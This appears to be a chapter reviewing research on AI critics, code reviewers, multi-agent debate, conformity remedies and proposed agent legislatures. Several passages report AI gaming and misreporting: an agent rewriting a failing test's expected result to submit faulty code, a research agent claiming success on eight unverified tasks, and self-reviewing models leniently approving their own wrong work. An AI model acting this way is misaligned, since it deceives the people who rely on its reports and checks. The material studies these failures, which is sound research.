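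The difference matters when evidence comes late. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a delivery arrived, and then a server log turns up that is ten times as likely if it did not. The odds go from 4 to 1 in favour of arrival to 10 to 4 against, so the agent should reverse its verdict. A rigid agent would keep the old verdict despite the log. A conforming agent would reverse it if its peers did, even if they were wrong and there were no log. To tell a careful agent from both, a developer has to test it on cases where it should change its answer and on cases where it should not.

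## Critics and arbiters that review a finished answer

A critic needs the same two-sided test, because it has to reject bad work and approve good work. When a debater defers, the transcript shows it changing its answer. A critic, which often sees the author's reasoning as well as the finished work, has no answer of its own to change. It defers by approving the work, and an approval given without checking looks the same as one given after a careful check.

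Youden's J, a standard statistical score, does for a critic what selectivity does for an agent in a debate:

J = share of wrong work rejected − share of right work rejected.

A perfect critic scores 1, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.

### How often critics approve flawed work

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models as reviewers, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. The same models had first worked as coding agents, carrying out chains of 20 requests on real Python projects, while hidden tests checked each result. Cuadron and Gupta collected 1,090 wrong implementations that the agents had submitted as finished. They paired each with a correct implementation of the same request from another attempt by the same agent. Every model reviewed all 2,180 without knowing which model had written each one.

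The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, approved 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations. No reviewer had a J above 0.15.

A stricter critic doesn't help much when J is this low. Suppose an author gets 80 of every 100 changes right, and a critic rejects 60% of the wrong changes and 50% of the right ones. The critic then rejects 12 wrong changes and 40 right ones, so more than three-quarters of its rejections are mistaken.

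These were hard cases. The code's authors had usually run their own tests before submitting the wrong code, which would have removed many of the obvious mistakes. Language models used the hidden tests to write descriptions of what the code should do. Models from three families audited every description, but a reviewer could still have missed a requirement that the description left unclear.

Reviewers did much better in *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which uses code that describes digital circuits. Each design has a correct version and a buggy one. The two best of the 12 reviewers, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged about 97% of the modules correctly. Only Llama 3.3 70B missed many bugs, but reviewers rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. On a harder set of designs, average accuracy fell from 86% to 67%.

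*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that false rejection was often the larger problem. Five models, including GPT-4o, frequently rejected correct programs even with the simplest prompt, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. Whether a critic is too lenient or too strict therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the code under review, so an approval rate from one setting does not reliably predict the rate in another.

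There are fewer measurements outside code. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had AI systems review clean copies of 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and a panel then judged their objections. For single models with a structured prompt, the panel found 3.4% to 22.7% of the objections clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. An author who accepted every technical-sounding objection would often damage a sound paper.

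### Critics that share a model with the author

Developers often ask a model to review what it has just written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write a fix for a real software problem, then rate its correctness from 0 to 10, either in the same conversation or in a new one.

When models rated code fixes in a new conversation, the probability that they rated a fix that passed the project's tests above one that failed was 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the rating came one turn after the fix, and to 0.89 when both were in the same reply. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for wrong code. In one test on insecure code, a model was five times as likely to approve the code when it was presented as the model's own earlier output. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

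The 0.99 is far better than the result for the reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study. Khullar and colleagues' models wrote each fix in a single step, so their failures may have been easier to spot than mistakes that the author's own tests had missed.

The leniency came from the code's position in the conversation, not from telling the model that it had written the code. The effect was much weaker when another model or a person had actually written it. A developer who tests a critic on a fixed set of examples will therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own work. Starting a fresh conversation is an easy remedy for the leniency.

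A critic that reviews an answer in a fresh conversation still has the same training as the model that wrote it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out scientific research, explains that models tend to give higher scores to text they find predictable, and a model's own output is predictable to it almost by definition. The survey argues that a panel of different models recovers some independence, but less as the models become more alike. Adjusting a judge's scores for its error rate shows how unreliable the judge is but adds no information about the work.

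In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026; not the Song who led the KAIROS study) tested how much a different model adds as a reviewer. Thirty pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the pieces, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

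The gain may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its being a different model from the author, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair. Reviews by a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, were no better than the author model's own. Song excluded one run after finding most of its results written word for word in the script that saved them, and could not verify the remaining same-model records.

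### A critic or a second look by the author

As in debate, some of the gain from review may come from the answering model's second attempt and not from the critic. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes designs that help separate the two effects. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and decides when its work is finished. Seven coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, attempted about 30 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 software fixes from SWE-bench Verified.

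In some designs, the author checked its own work. Others used a separate critic, always the cheaper model Qwen3.7-Plus. The critic started in a fresh conversation with the task and the author's changes. It could run programs in the author's workspace but wasn't allowed to alter the work. If the critic approved, the review ended. If it objected, the author could revise the work, and the harness accepted the revision without another review.

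The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. Without any added check, the models solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks.

| Type of check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction to the author to test its work | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| Request to the author to inspect its changes before finishing | +0.7 | +0.5 |
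| Message that the task is incomplete, sent without any check | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 |
| Critic sees the changes and starts from the task | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Critic sees the changes and starts from the author's claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Critic also sees the author's full record and starts from the task | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Critic also sees the author's full record and starts from its claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |

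The unchecked message is a rough control, because it sends the author back without information about what is wrong. Its best version, which could also interrupt an author that had used 80% of its time, came close to the best critic on SWE-bench (+6.2 against +6.6) but trailed the best critic by 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench. A good part of the critic's benefit may therefore come from the extra attempt.

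The critic was much cheaper, though. It raised total cost by 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by no more than 4% on SWE-bench, while the unchecked message raised it by 48% to 76%. An author that received the message typically worked for another 12 to 19 steps, whether or not anything needed fixing. A critic can pass many correct solutions without further work.

A critic that uses little compute can help because checking is often easier than solving. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then judged their own steps. The share of steps they judged correctly was larger than the share they had written correctly. The two shares would be equal for a model that approved every step, so the difference shows only that the models caught some of their own errors.

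### What the critic sees, and how many critics to use

A critic that reads the author's reasoning has more information, but it also reads the author's arguments for the work. Zhang and colleagues' critics did better with the full record on Terminal-Bench, but results were mixed on SWE-bench. On 18 visual tasks, such as building a game or a spreadsheet, people compared the results without knowing which design had produced them. They preferred the reviewed version to the unreviewed one by a net 21.2 points when the critic saw only the changes, and by 13.2 points when it saw the full record. The full record also made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive on the coding tasks.

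This is the closest these experiments come to testing whether confident explanations make a critic lenient, but it is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues did not vary how confident the explanations were, and their prompts told the critic to distrust the author's claims, which may have limited any deference. An experiment could attach explanations of varying confidence to the same flawed work and count how often the critic approves it.

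Adding rounds or critics helped a little on Terminal-Bench.

| Review design | Accuracy | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

In later rounds, the critic received its own earlier checklist along with the revised work. When there were several critics, none saw another's verdict, and a single objection sent the work back. Four critics cost 19% less than four rounds because the author revised only once, after reading all the objections together.

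With about 30 tasks, differences of one or two points could be due to chance. The averages also hide large differences between models. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% and lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. All four critics ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, so a mistake that model tends to miss would probably get past all of them. Mixing models does not guarantee better reviews. In *RTLReviewBench*, a majority vote of three models from different providers only matched the best single reviewer.

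### Why a failing test is harder to ignore

In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an agent running on MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in lines containing a network address. The critic ran the pattern on a line where the date came before the address, and the pattern found nothing. The critic reported the line, the expected date and the empty result, and the agent debugged the pattern until it worked. In a run without a critic, the same model wrote its own tests, and one failed. It treated the test as wrong, changed the expected result and submitted a faulty pattern.

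An author can answer an opinion with another opinion, and the more persuasive of the two may win even if it is wrong. A failing test is something the author can run for itself, and the result doesn't depend on the critic's title, confidence or model. In another task, the critic found that a program wrote a minus sign that the required file format had no room for, and the author reproduced the fault before changing anything.

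Failing tests also help the agent that wrote the code find its mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta gave coding agents a truthful message that said only "verification failed". GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their mistakes after one such message and 54% to 59% after eight rounds. Naming the failing tests once led to as many repairs as about three rounds of the bare message. Restarting the agent without a message did not help.

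These agents had an unusually good critic because its messages came from the project developers' hidden tests. A critic that writes its own test can get the expected result wrong, or test something the task never required. A correct diagnosis can also come too late, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, where the critic found a real fault in how a program cleaned up after a cancelled job but the author ran out of time before fixing it.

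Ding and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about research agents, arguing that a check the author can't write or influence, such as an outside test or measurement, recovers the most independence. They cite an audit in which a research agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the results had passed verification. Other people can repeat such checks only if they have the materials. Of the 24 working systems the survey examined, 83% had published their code, but only 38% had published the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

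### Whether authors accept criticism too easily

Agents seldom ignored a rejection of their work in these experiments. After Zhang and colleagues' harness sent a message that the task was incomplete, agents changed files in 86% to 96% of runs, depending on the model. After a message that only requested an inspection of their changes, they changed files in 38% to 66% of runs. Some of the changed files may have been new tests, but the gap suggests that agents make changes more often after a claim of failure than after a request to look again.

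This willingness is useful when the critic is right but risky when it isn't. Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random, with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra writing the code. The work was still correct after about 98% of the needless repair rounds, but the small losses added up over a chain of 20 requests. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most two points, while rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of having a checker. The strict reviewers in the same study rejected about half of the correct code.

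*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a false accusation, and breaks the failure into steps. The agent may accept the blame, it may then act against the evidence, and its tools may let it do the damage. A developer can intervene at any step, for example by requiring the agent to reproduce a fault before changing anything.

### An arbiter that can overturn the majority

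An arbiter is only useful if some disagreement remains after the debate. Almost none remained among Shu's judges, so a test-based ballot lost its effect. The three agents in *Minority Sentinel* (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) still split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions after two rounds, and the lone agent was right on 175 of them. A perfect arbiter would have raised the panel's accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

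He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the complete debates and let it rule. It overturned 164 majorities, and 70 of those decisions were right, a precision of 42.7%. The effect on accuracy is

net gain = (right overturns − wrong overturns) ÷ all questions = (70 − 94) ÷ 1,754 = −1.37 points.

When GPT-4o overturned a majority, it was right more often than the 25.5% expected from overturning majorities at random. But overturning a majority helps only when the lone agent is more likely to be right than the majority, and GPT-4o did it too readily.

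He and colleagues then trained a small statistical model that combines many simple decision trees to estimate the chance that the lone agent was right. The model uses 22 facts about each debate. Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the lone agent kept its position, whether it brought new arguments and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which scored each side's reasoning and counted the agents that switched without giving a real reason. The model relied most on the endorsements. If the lone agent's reasoning had won nearly as much support as the majority's, the majority was less likely to be right than the vote suggested.

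The rule overturned a majority only when its estimate passed a high threshold, between 0.60 and 0.94 depending on the question set. Of its 48 overturns, 39 were right (81.2% precision), for a net gain of 1.71 points. This was about a sixth of what a perfect arbiter could have gained. The rule worked best on school maths problems, where all 11 overturns were right.

He and colleagues argue that the rule succeeded because it isn't a language model and so doesn't share the agents' blind spots. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the rule learned from cases with known answers and had a tuned threshold, while GPT-4o had neither. The rule may have done better partly because it was more cautious, and a language model that gave a probability and overturned only the clearest cases might also have produced a gain. He and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same predictions they used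 for scoring, which probably overstates the rule's gain. With the best single threshold for all six question sets, the gain fell to 1.08 points.

The count of wrong overturns may also be too high. It appears to be based on the assumption that the majority was right whenever the lone agent was wrong. On questions with more than two options, both can be wrong, and overturning the majority then does no harm. Taken literally, the published counts mean that unanimous panels were right 74.2% of the time and split panels 74.5%, which would be surprising. If some of the 94 wrong overturns were harmless, GPT-4o did less damage as an arbiter than the net loss suggests.

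## Ways to protect independent judgement

Developers have tried to protect agents from conformity by changing what the agents read, whom they hear from and how agreeable their instructions make them. Each remedy can stop an agent from adopting another's mistake, but it can also stop the agent from accepting a correction, and the two effects matter equally.

### Telling agents to think for themselves

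The simplest remedy is to tell agents to stay independent, and Hao and colleagues tested such an instruction on the 5,200 agent-question pairs from their GPT-4o experiment. They trained a statistical model to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, using only information available after the blind vote and excluding the right answers. Given one agent that had followed its peers and one that hadn't, the model scored the follower higher 80% of the time. They then added the instruction for the 20% of pairs with the highest scores, and separately for a random 20%. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

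| Pairs that got the instruction | Right answers lost to peers | Wrong answers corrected by peers | Wrong answers swapped for a peer's wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% most likely to follow | −1.44 | −2.12 | −5.48 | −0.77 |
| Random 20% | −0.67 | −1.54 | −1.44 | −1.06 |

The instruction made the likely followers copy less, but it seems to have prevented slightly more corrections than mistakes. Most of the changes it stopped were from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy. The margin of error for the change in the first group's accuracy runs from −3.46 to +2.02 points, so the test didn't show a gain, though a small one is possible.

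The model could predict which agents would follow, but not reliably whether following would help. When Hao and colleagues trained a version to predict only harmful adoptions, it ranked a pair of agents correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The instruction did work when they used the answer key to limit it to agents that had started with the right answer and kept it when asked again. When they gave the instruction to the fifth of these agents at highest risk, harmful adoption fell by 13.61 points and accuracy rose by 14.63. But because all of these agents had started with the right answer, the instruction could not prevent any corrections.

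If a remedy blocks good and bad adoptions in equal proportion,

change in accuracy = share of adoptions blocked × (harmful adoptions − beneficial adoptions) ÷ all answers.

Blocking every answer change that counted as conformity in the original experiment would have led to 54 fewer right answers overall, a drop of about one point. A remedy that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones will block good changes along with bad ones, so it helps only where peers do more harm than good. To do better, it needs a signal that correlates with being right, such as a test result, a track record or calibrated confidence.

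### Recording votes and evidence before agents talk

A developer can record each agent's vote, and any outside evidence, before the agents read one another's responses. The agents can still debate afterwards, but the record preserves any disagreement that the debate would remove. Among Shu's seven code judges, replacing one vote with a test result could change a few verdicts before the debate but none after it.

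Using the blind majority as the final answer goes further, because it gives up every correction debate would have made. In Li, Liu and Yuen's debates among small open models, the corrections lost would have far outnumbered the collapses prevented. For GPT-4o, the loss was about 1.1 points, which the agents could recover by reconsidering alone. Hao and colleagues also counted the tokens each procedure used. The copies answered again only when their blind votes had disagreed, on about a fifth of questions.

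| Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One copy answers | 75.13% | 700 |
| Five copies vote blind | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Five copies vote, then reconsider alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Five copies vote, then read one another's reasons | 77.35% | 7,019 |

A developer can add outside evidence to the vote without losing any corrections, as long as the agents remain free to revise their answers. The evidence can also show which answer is right, which rearranging the agents' own opinions cannot do.

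### Hiding which answer is whose

In a typical debate, an agent reads its previous answer, labelled as its own, followed by the opinions of "other agents". Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed these labels and listed the two answers in random order as Agent Opinion 1 and Agent Opinion 2, so nothing in the prompt showed the agent which one it had written.

For cases in which an agent and its single peer had disagreed, the study measured conformity, the share in which the agent next gives its peer's earlier answer, and obstinacy, the share in which it repeats its own. The conformity measure has no re-ask control, so it includes some instability.

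The same group had earlier devised the model of debate in which each agent keeps a tally of marks and adds one for every answer it reads. In the new version, an agent can give more weight to a peer's answer than to its own. Suppose an agent has three marks for its own answer and two for its peer's. If it adds one mark for its own and three for its peer's, its chance of switching is (2 + 3) ÷ 9, or 56%. If it adds two for each, the chance is (2 + 2) ÷ 9, or 44%. Removing the labels should make the weights equal, so Choi and colleagues define the effect of the labels as

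identity bias = (conformity − obstinacy, with labels) − (conformity − obstinacy, without labels).

A positive value means that the labels tilt the agent towards its peer, and a negative value towards itself. The value in the example is 0.22. The next table gives the results for medical exam questions. Four of the models date from 2024 and GPT-OSS-20B from 2025.

| Model | With labels: took peer's answer | With labels: kept own | Without labels: took peer's answer | Without labels: kept own |
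|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

Identity bias was positive in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, and both exceptions involved Mistral-7B. Without labels, most models chose each of the two answers about equally often, as one would expect if copies of a model can't tell their own work from a peer's.

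Removing the labels seems to prevent few corrections. On the medical questions, Qwen-32B's rate of giving up a right answer for a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3% without labels, while its rate of adopting a peer's right answer fell by only 14.9%. Yet Choi and colleagues report that accuracy stayed largely unchanged across the models and question sets they compared.

These results are hard to reconcile. When one of two copies is right and the other wrong, the right one can be misled and the wrong one corrected, so opportunities for each should be about equally common. Cutting misleading changes by 64.3% and corrections by 14.9% should then raise the agents' accuracy, unless corrections were originally more than four times as frequent as misleading changes. Choi and colleagues prove that anonymity can't bring a systematic gain in the tally model, because it adds no new evidence. But the tally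 model doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't explain why anonymity would reduce corrections less than misleading changes. The medical result for Qwen-32B may be one of the more favourable cases, or a majority vote may hide changes in individual agents.

Anonymity can also remove a useful reason for an agent to keep its answer. Choi and colleagues examined five cases in which a Llama-8B agent kept its correct answer when responses were labelled but lost it when they were anonymous. In four, the agent weighed all the responses equally and reached a wrong conclusion. They chose cases where anonymity had failed, so these don't show how often it fails.

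Hiding agents' identities could also hide real expertise. In a group of Qwen-7B agents with different personas, anonymity cut how often agents followed a "Doctor" from 52.2% to 34.8% and a generic "Assistant" from 64.3% to 42.9%, a drop of a third in each case. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 23 and 14 cases. The two personas were also about equally accurate, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when one peer deserves more trust.

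Anonymity removes an agent's preference for peers, but the agent can still count how many peers gave each answer and be swayed by the majority. Shu's judges became almost unanimous after reading anonymous verdicts, and Hu and Qu's small models followed a repeated answer at least as readily when it was not attributed to a speaker.

### Choosing which peers an agent reads

One way to protect an agent's judgement is to limit which peers' answers it reads. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose, after each round of debate, which peers each agent would read in the next. Three agents with different personas, such as a rigorous formalist and a creative explorer, debated for up to three rounds. The network's inputs were each agent's identity and a text-comparison program's scores for how similar each pair's conclusions and reasoning were.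 A second network adjusted how randomly each agent chose its words. Training rewarded both networks when the group's final answer was right and left the language models unchanged.

Each row of the table shows average accuracy on three or four sets of questions. For the two newer commercial models, Wu and colleagues made comparisons only with other forms of debate.

| Model and questions | Blind majority vote | Ordinary debate | Debate with selected peers |
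|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 65.2% | 65.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, other subjects | 68.2% | 65.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, maths | 55.5% | 56.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, other subjects | 68.9% | 69.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, maths | – | 49.3% | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, other subjects | – | 61.7% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, maths | – | 51.1% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, other subjects | – | 72.0% | 78.7% |

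These are the largest gains over ordinary debate among the remedies that leave the agents' own models unchanged. Some come from small samples. For example, Claude's rise from 60.0% to 76.7% on one set of 30 maths problems amounts to five more correct answers.

The selector's success is surprising because, in use, it sees neither the question nor the right answer. But it was trained on questions with known answers and may have learned signs that tend to go with being right. For example, one persona may be right more often than another, or an agent whose reasoning resembles nobody else's may be a poor guide. Since accuracy rose, the selector and the second network together must have prevented more mistakes than corrections. Removing the selector hurt accuracy most, but removing the second network also hurt it, so limiting who reads whom doesn't explain the whole gain.

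The method needs training questions like the ones the panel will face. Training on one set of questions took about four and a half hours on a single graphics card. On maths with Qwen3-8B, the debates used about 10,900 tokens per question, compared with 33,500 for ordinary debate and 4,500 for the blind vote.

### Mixing agreeable and disagreeable agents

A developer can also change how readily agents agree. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) used instructions to set agents' agreeableness from 1 to 8. A "troublemaker" at level 1 puts independent reasoning first and is willing to disagree, while a "peacemaker" at level 8 seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers. They tested every combination of levels in two-agent debates, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

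On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, pairs of Qwen agents scored 83.62% without such instructions. With them, accuracy ranged from 81.98% for two peacemakers to 83.87% for the best of 45 combinations of levels, a gain of a quarter of a point. Pairs with one Qwen and one Llama agent varied more, from 78.95% to 82.06%, compared with 81.00% without the instructions.

Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, because an agent that is somewhat willing to agree can still accept a correction. However, the Qwen and Llama pair did best on CommonsenseQA when both agents were troublemakers. Picking the best of 45 or 81 combinations on the same questions also favours pairs that scored well by chance. Even the best pairs scored below the 85.50% that a single Qwen agent reached alone. The evidence supports avoiding two very agreeable agents but gives little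 reason to expect a gain from any particular mixture.

Their measure of failure also penalizes stubbornness. A debate "collapses" if it starts with one agent right and the other wrong and doesn't end with both right. A debate that ends in disagreement therefore counts as a collapse, just as one that ends in agreement on the wrong answer does.

### An agent assigned to dissent

*Silence is Not Consensus* by Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) uses a "Catfish" agent to disagree when a group of medical agents settles on a diagnosis too quickly. The name comes from the idea that a catfish keeps sardines in a tank moving. An agent given this role may still agree with the group.

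A moderator first rates the difficulty of the case. In simple cases, the Catfish reviews the moderator's draft diagnosis. In harder ones, it joins a panel of specialists and looks for weak reasoning or missed diagnoses. In the hardest, it moves between several teams and chooses its own medical persona. Its tone ranges from a gentle prompt to a direct challenge, depending on how quickly the others have converged. The discussion stops after two challenges in a row fail to produce real disagreement, or after a fixed number of rounds.

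Wang and colleagues measured how often groups reached an answer without meaningful discussion, which they call silent agreement. On difficult questions from two medical datasets, MedQA and PubMedQA, two earlier multi-agent systems did this in 61% to 89% of cases. With the Catfish, the rates fell to 17% and 11%.

They treat silence as a main cause of wrong diagnoses, but their figures support this only weakly. On MedQA, silent cases made up 61.0% of all cases and 68.1% of errors for one of the earlier systems, as one would expect if silence did harm. For the other system, silent cases made up 64.0% of all cases but only 61.9% of errors. Agents may stay silent because they share a mistake or because the answer is clear.

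Across nine sets of questions, the full system scored 12.73 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1, the best earlier model. The system ran on o3-mini, a 2025 model, and averaged about 45%, compared with about 28% for o3-mini alone. The full system includes a moderator, specialists and extra rounds as well as the dissenter, so these results don't show how much the dissenter contributed.

The harm a dissenter can do also depends on how hard the questions are. GPT-4o scored between 6% and 32% on these sets, so a dissenter had few right answers to spoil and many wrong ones to correct. On routine cases, where the first diagnosis is usually right, the same challenges could easily do net harm. The lighter treatment of simple cases may limit this harm if the moderator rates their difficulty correctly.

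### Assigned and sincere dissent

Wang and colleagues base the Catfish on research into devil's advocates and on studies in which constructive disagreement helped human groups notice overlooked evidence. But an assigned dissenter may be less effective than a real one. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that groups of people came up with more and better ideas when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate.

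In Asch's experiments, a scripted dissenter who gave an even worse answer than the majority still cut subjects' errors sharply, and the subjects believed that he meant it. For people, then, dissent may help largely because it appears sincere, and that appearance is lost when everyone knows the dissenter is playing a role.

When an independent agent sincerely disagrees with the panel, its vote is itself a reason to doubt the panel. If the agent was instructed to disagree, only the content of its objection counts as evidence.

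Among agents, the closest to a sincere dissenter is one whose blind vote differed from the majority's. A developer can find this dissent just by recording the votes, but there is none when all the agents make the same mistake, as Kohli's nine judges sometimes did. In such cases, an assigned dissenter could at least raise an objection that no agent held. The others might not take it seriously, since Qian's agents rarely changed their option even when their partner was secretly instructed to oppose them.

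### Advocates with fixed sides before a judge

The last remedy prevents two agents from conforming to each other by assigning them opposite sides and letting a judge decide. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute. In a small test, two debaters took turns revealing a total of six pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that had to identify it. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The program was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels.

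In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposing answers to questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the debate.

In both tests, the debaters had information that the judge lacked, so the judge had much to gain from hearing them. If the judge already knows as much as the debaters, one of them adds only the best case for a wrong answer. Neither debater may change sides, so they can't correct each other, and every correction depends on the judge.

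Later results give reasons for caution about the judge. In two-agent debates run by Yao and colleagues, the agents could change their answers, and a Qwen3-32B judge had to choose one of them. For pairs of Qwen agents, adding the judge raised accuracy from 83.62% to 86.65% on CommonsenseQA and from 66.60% to 71.10% on MMLU-Pro, both higher than a single Qwen agent's accuracy. But when one agent had started right and the other wrong, the final answer was still wrong 41.27% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 45.78% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Much of the judge's benefit may therefore come from settling disagreements that a pair can't settle by voting.

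Yao and colleagues tested eight levels of agreeableness in the judge and found that they made little difference to accuracy. The advocates' strength may matter more when they are unequal, since Min Choi, Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that one debater on a larger model usually beat two on a smaller one. The advocates' confidence would help a judge little, because debating agents on both sides tend to be overconfident.

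## What the findings imply for courts and legislatures of agents

A judge hearing two advocates already forms a small court with them, and some developers want to give agents whole institutions with power over other agents. The most detailed design had no results when it was published. In the main trial of agents as lawmakers, a single model played every member of each assembly.

### A government for agents with different owners

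In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a government for agents that belong to different people and companies, where no single owner can inspect all the agents or write their instructions. Under their proposal, agents make the rules, software carries them out, and humans settle disputes and punish misconduct. The rules are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Ruan and Zhang work for the NetX Foundation, which is building a blockchain platform for agents, so they are promoting their own design.

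In AgentCity, humans write the constitution and the rules of procedure, and agents can't change either. The laws that agents pass are like work orders. They split a job into tasks and set each task's budget, deadline and quality threshold.

Each branch sees only part of the record. The agents that legislate see how well past work went, but not what happened inside the software. Those who carry out the work see the contract but not the debate behind it. The human adjudicators see the audit trail and the voting record. They can freeze work, penalise an agent's owner and amend the constitution, but they can't start legislation or do the work themselves.

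A proposal needs five sponsors. The Regulator, an agent supplied with the system, publishes data on past performance, and the members take a straw poll. They then discuss the proposals for up to three rounds, in random speaking order, while the Speaker, another supplied agent, keeps minority positions on the ballot. Finally, each member ranks all the proposals. Every member has one vote, and the result is valid only if 60% of members take part.

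The winner is the proposal that beats the most rivals in head-to-head comparisons. Suppose seven members rank proposals A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. A has the most first-place votes, but four members prefer B to A and five prefer B to C, so B wins. A program checks the winning proposal against the constitution before it takes effect.

The straw poll is a useful safeguard as long as members answer before seeing one another's choices, because it records disagreement that discussion might remove. However, the ranking made after discussion decides the outcome. All members also read the same briefing from the Regulator, so an error in it would reach all of them. Ruan and Zhang assume the supplied agents are trustworthy and leave compromised agents to later work.

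They also plan to detect secret voting blocs by flagging members whose rankings are too similar. Their calculation assumes that honest members' rankings are unrelated. But their planned experiment mostly uses one model at a low temperature, with different personas and skills. Copies of one model may rank proposals alike without colluding, so the detector can't distinguish a conspiracy from conformity or shared training.

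The April 2026 version of the paper has no results on any of this. The main experiment was still in progress, and a pilot with five agents and imitation contracts had shown only that the set-up was workable. The plan is to run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four forms of government, from no rules to the full system, with ten runs of each.

Ruan and Zhang predict that members will reorder their rankings noticeably between the straw poll and the final vote, and would take no change as a sign that discussion is only a formality. But a legislature in which everyone joined the majority would also pass this test, because joining the majority changes rankings. None of the four set-ups has members vote twice without talking, which would show how much rankings change on their own.

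They also expect at least 30% of dissenting proposals to reach the ballot and win more than 10% of first preferences, which is a better test of whether dissent survives. But they would count the prediction as refuted only if no dissenting proposal survived, so a legislature that lost nearly all of its dissent would neither meet the prediction nor refute it.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), an earlier working paper, proposes sending disputes to a "Judicial DAO", a decentralised autonomous organisation that governs itself through rules and votes on a blockchain. The paper had not gone through peer review, and its main example, a cross-border payment between financial firms, is a scenario, not an experiment. The design depends on NetX's own platform and digital token.

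### Forty constitutions

Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, ran 40 sessions in April 2026 in which agents drafted a constitution for an imaginary nation of AI agents. Six model families took part, including DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2. In each session, one model played every role: a neutral Secretary and five debaters with fixed outlooks, such as a Libertarian and a Communitarian. Half of the sessions added an authoritarian opponent, the Hegemon.

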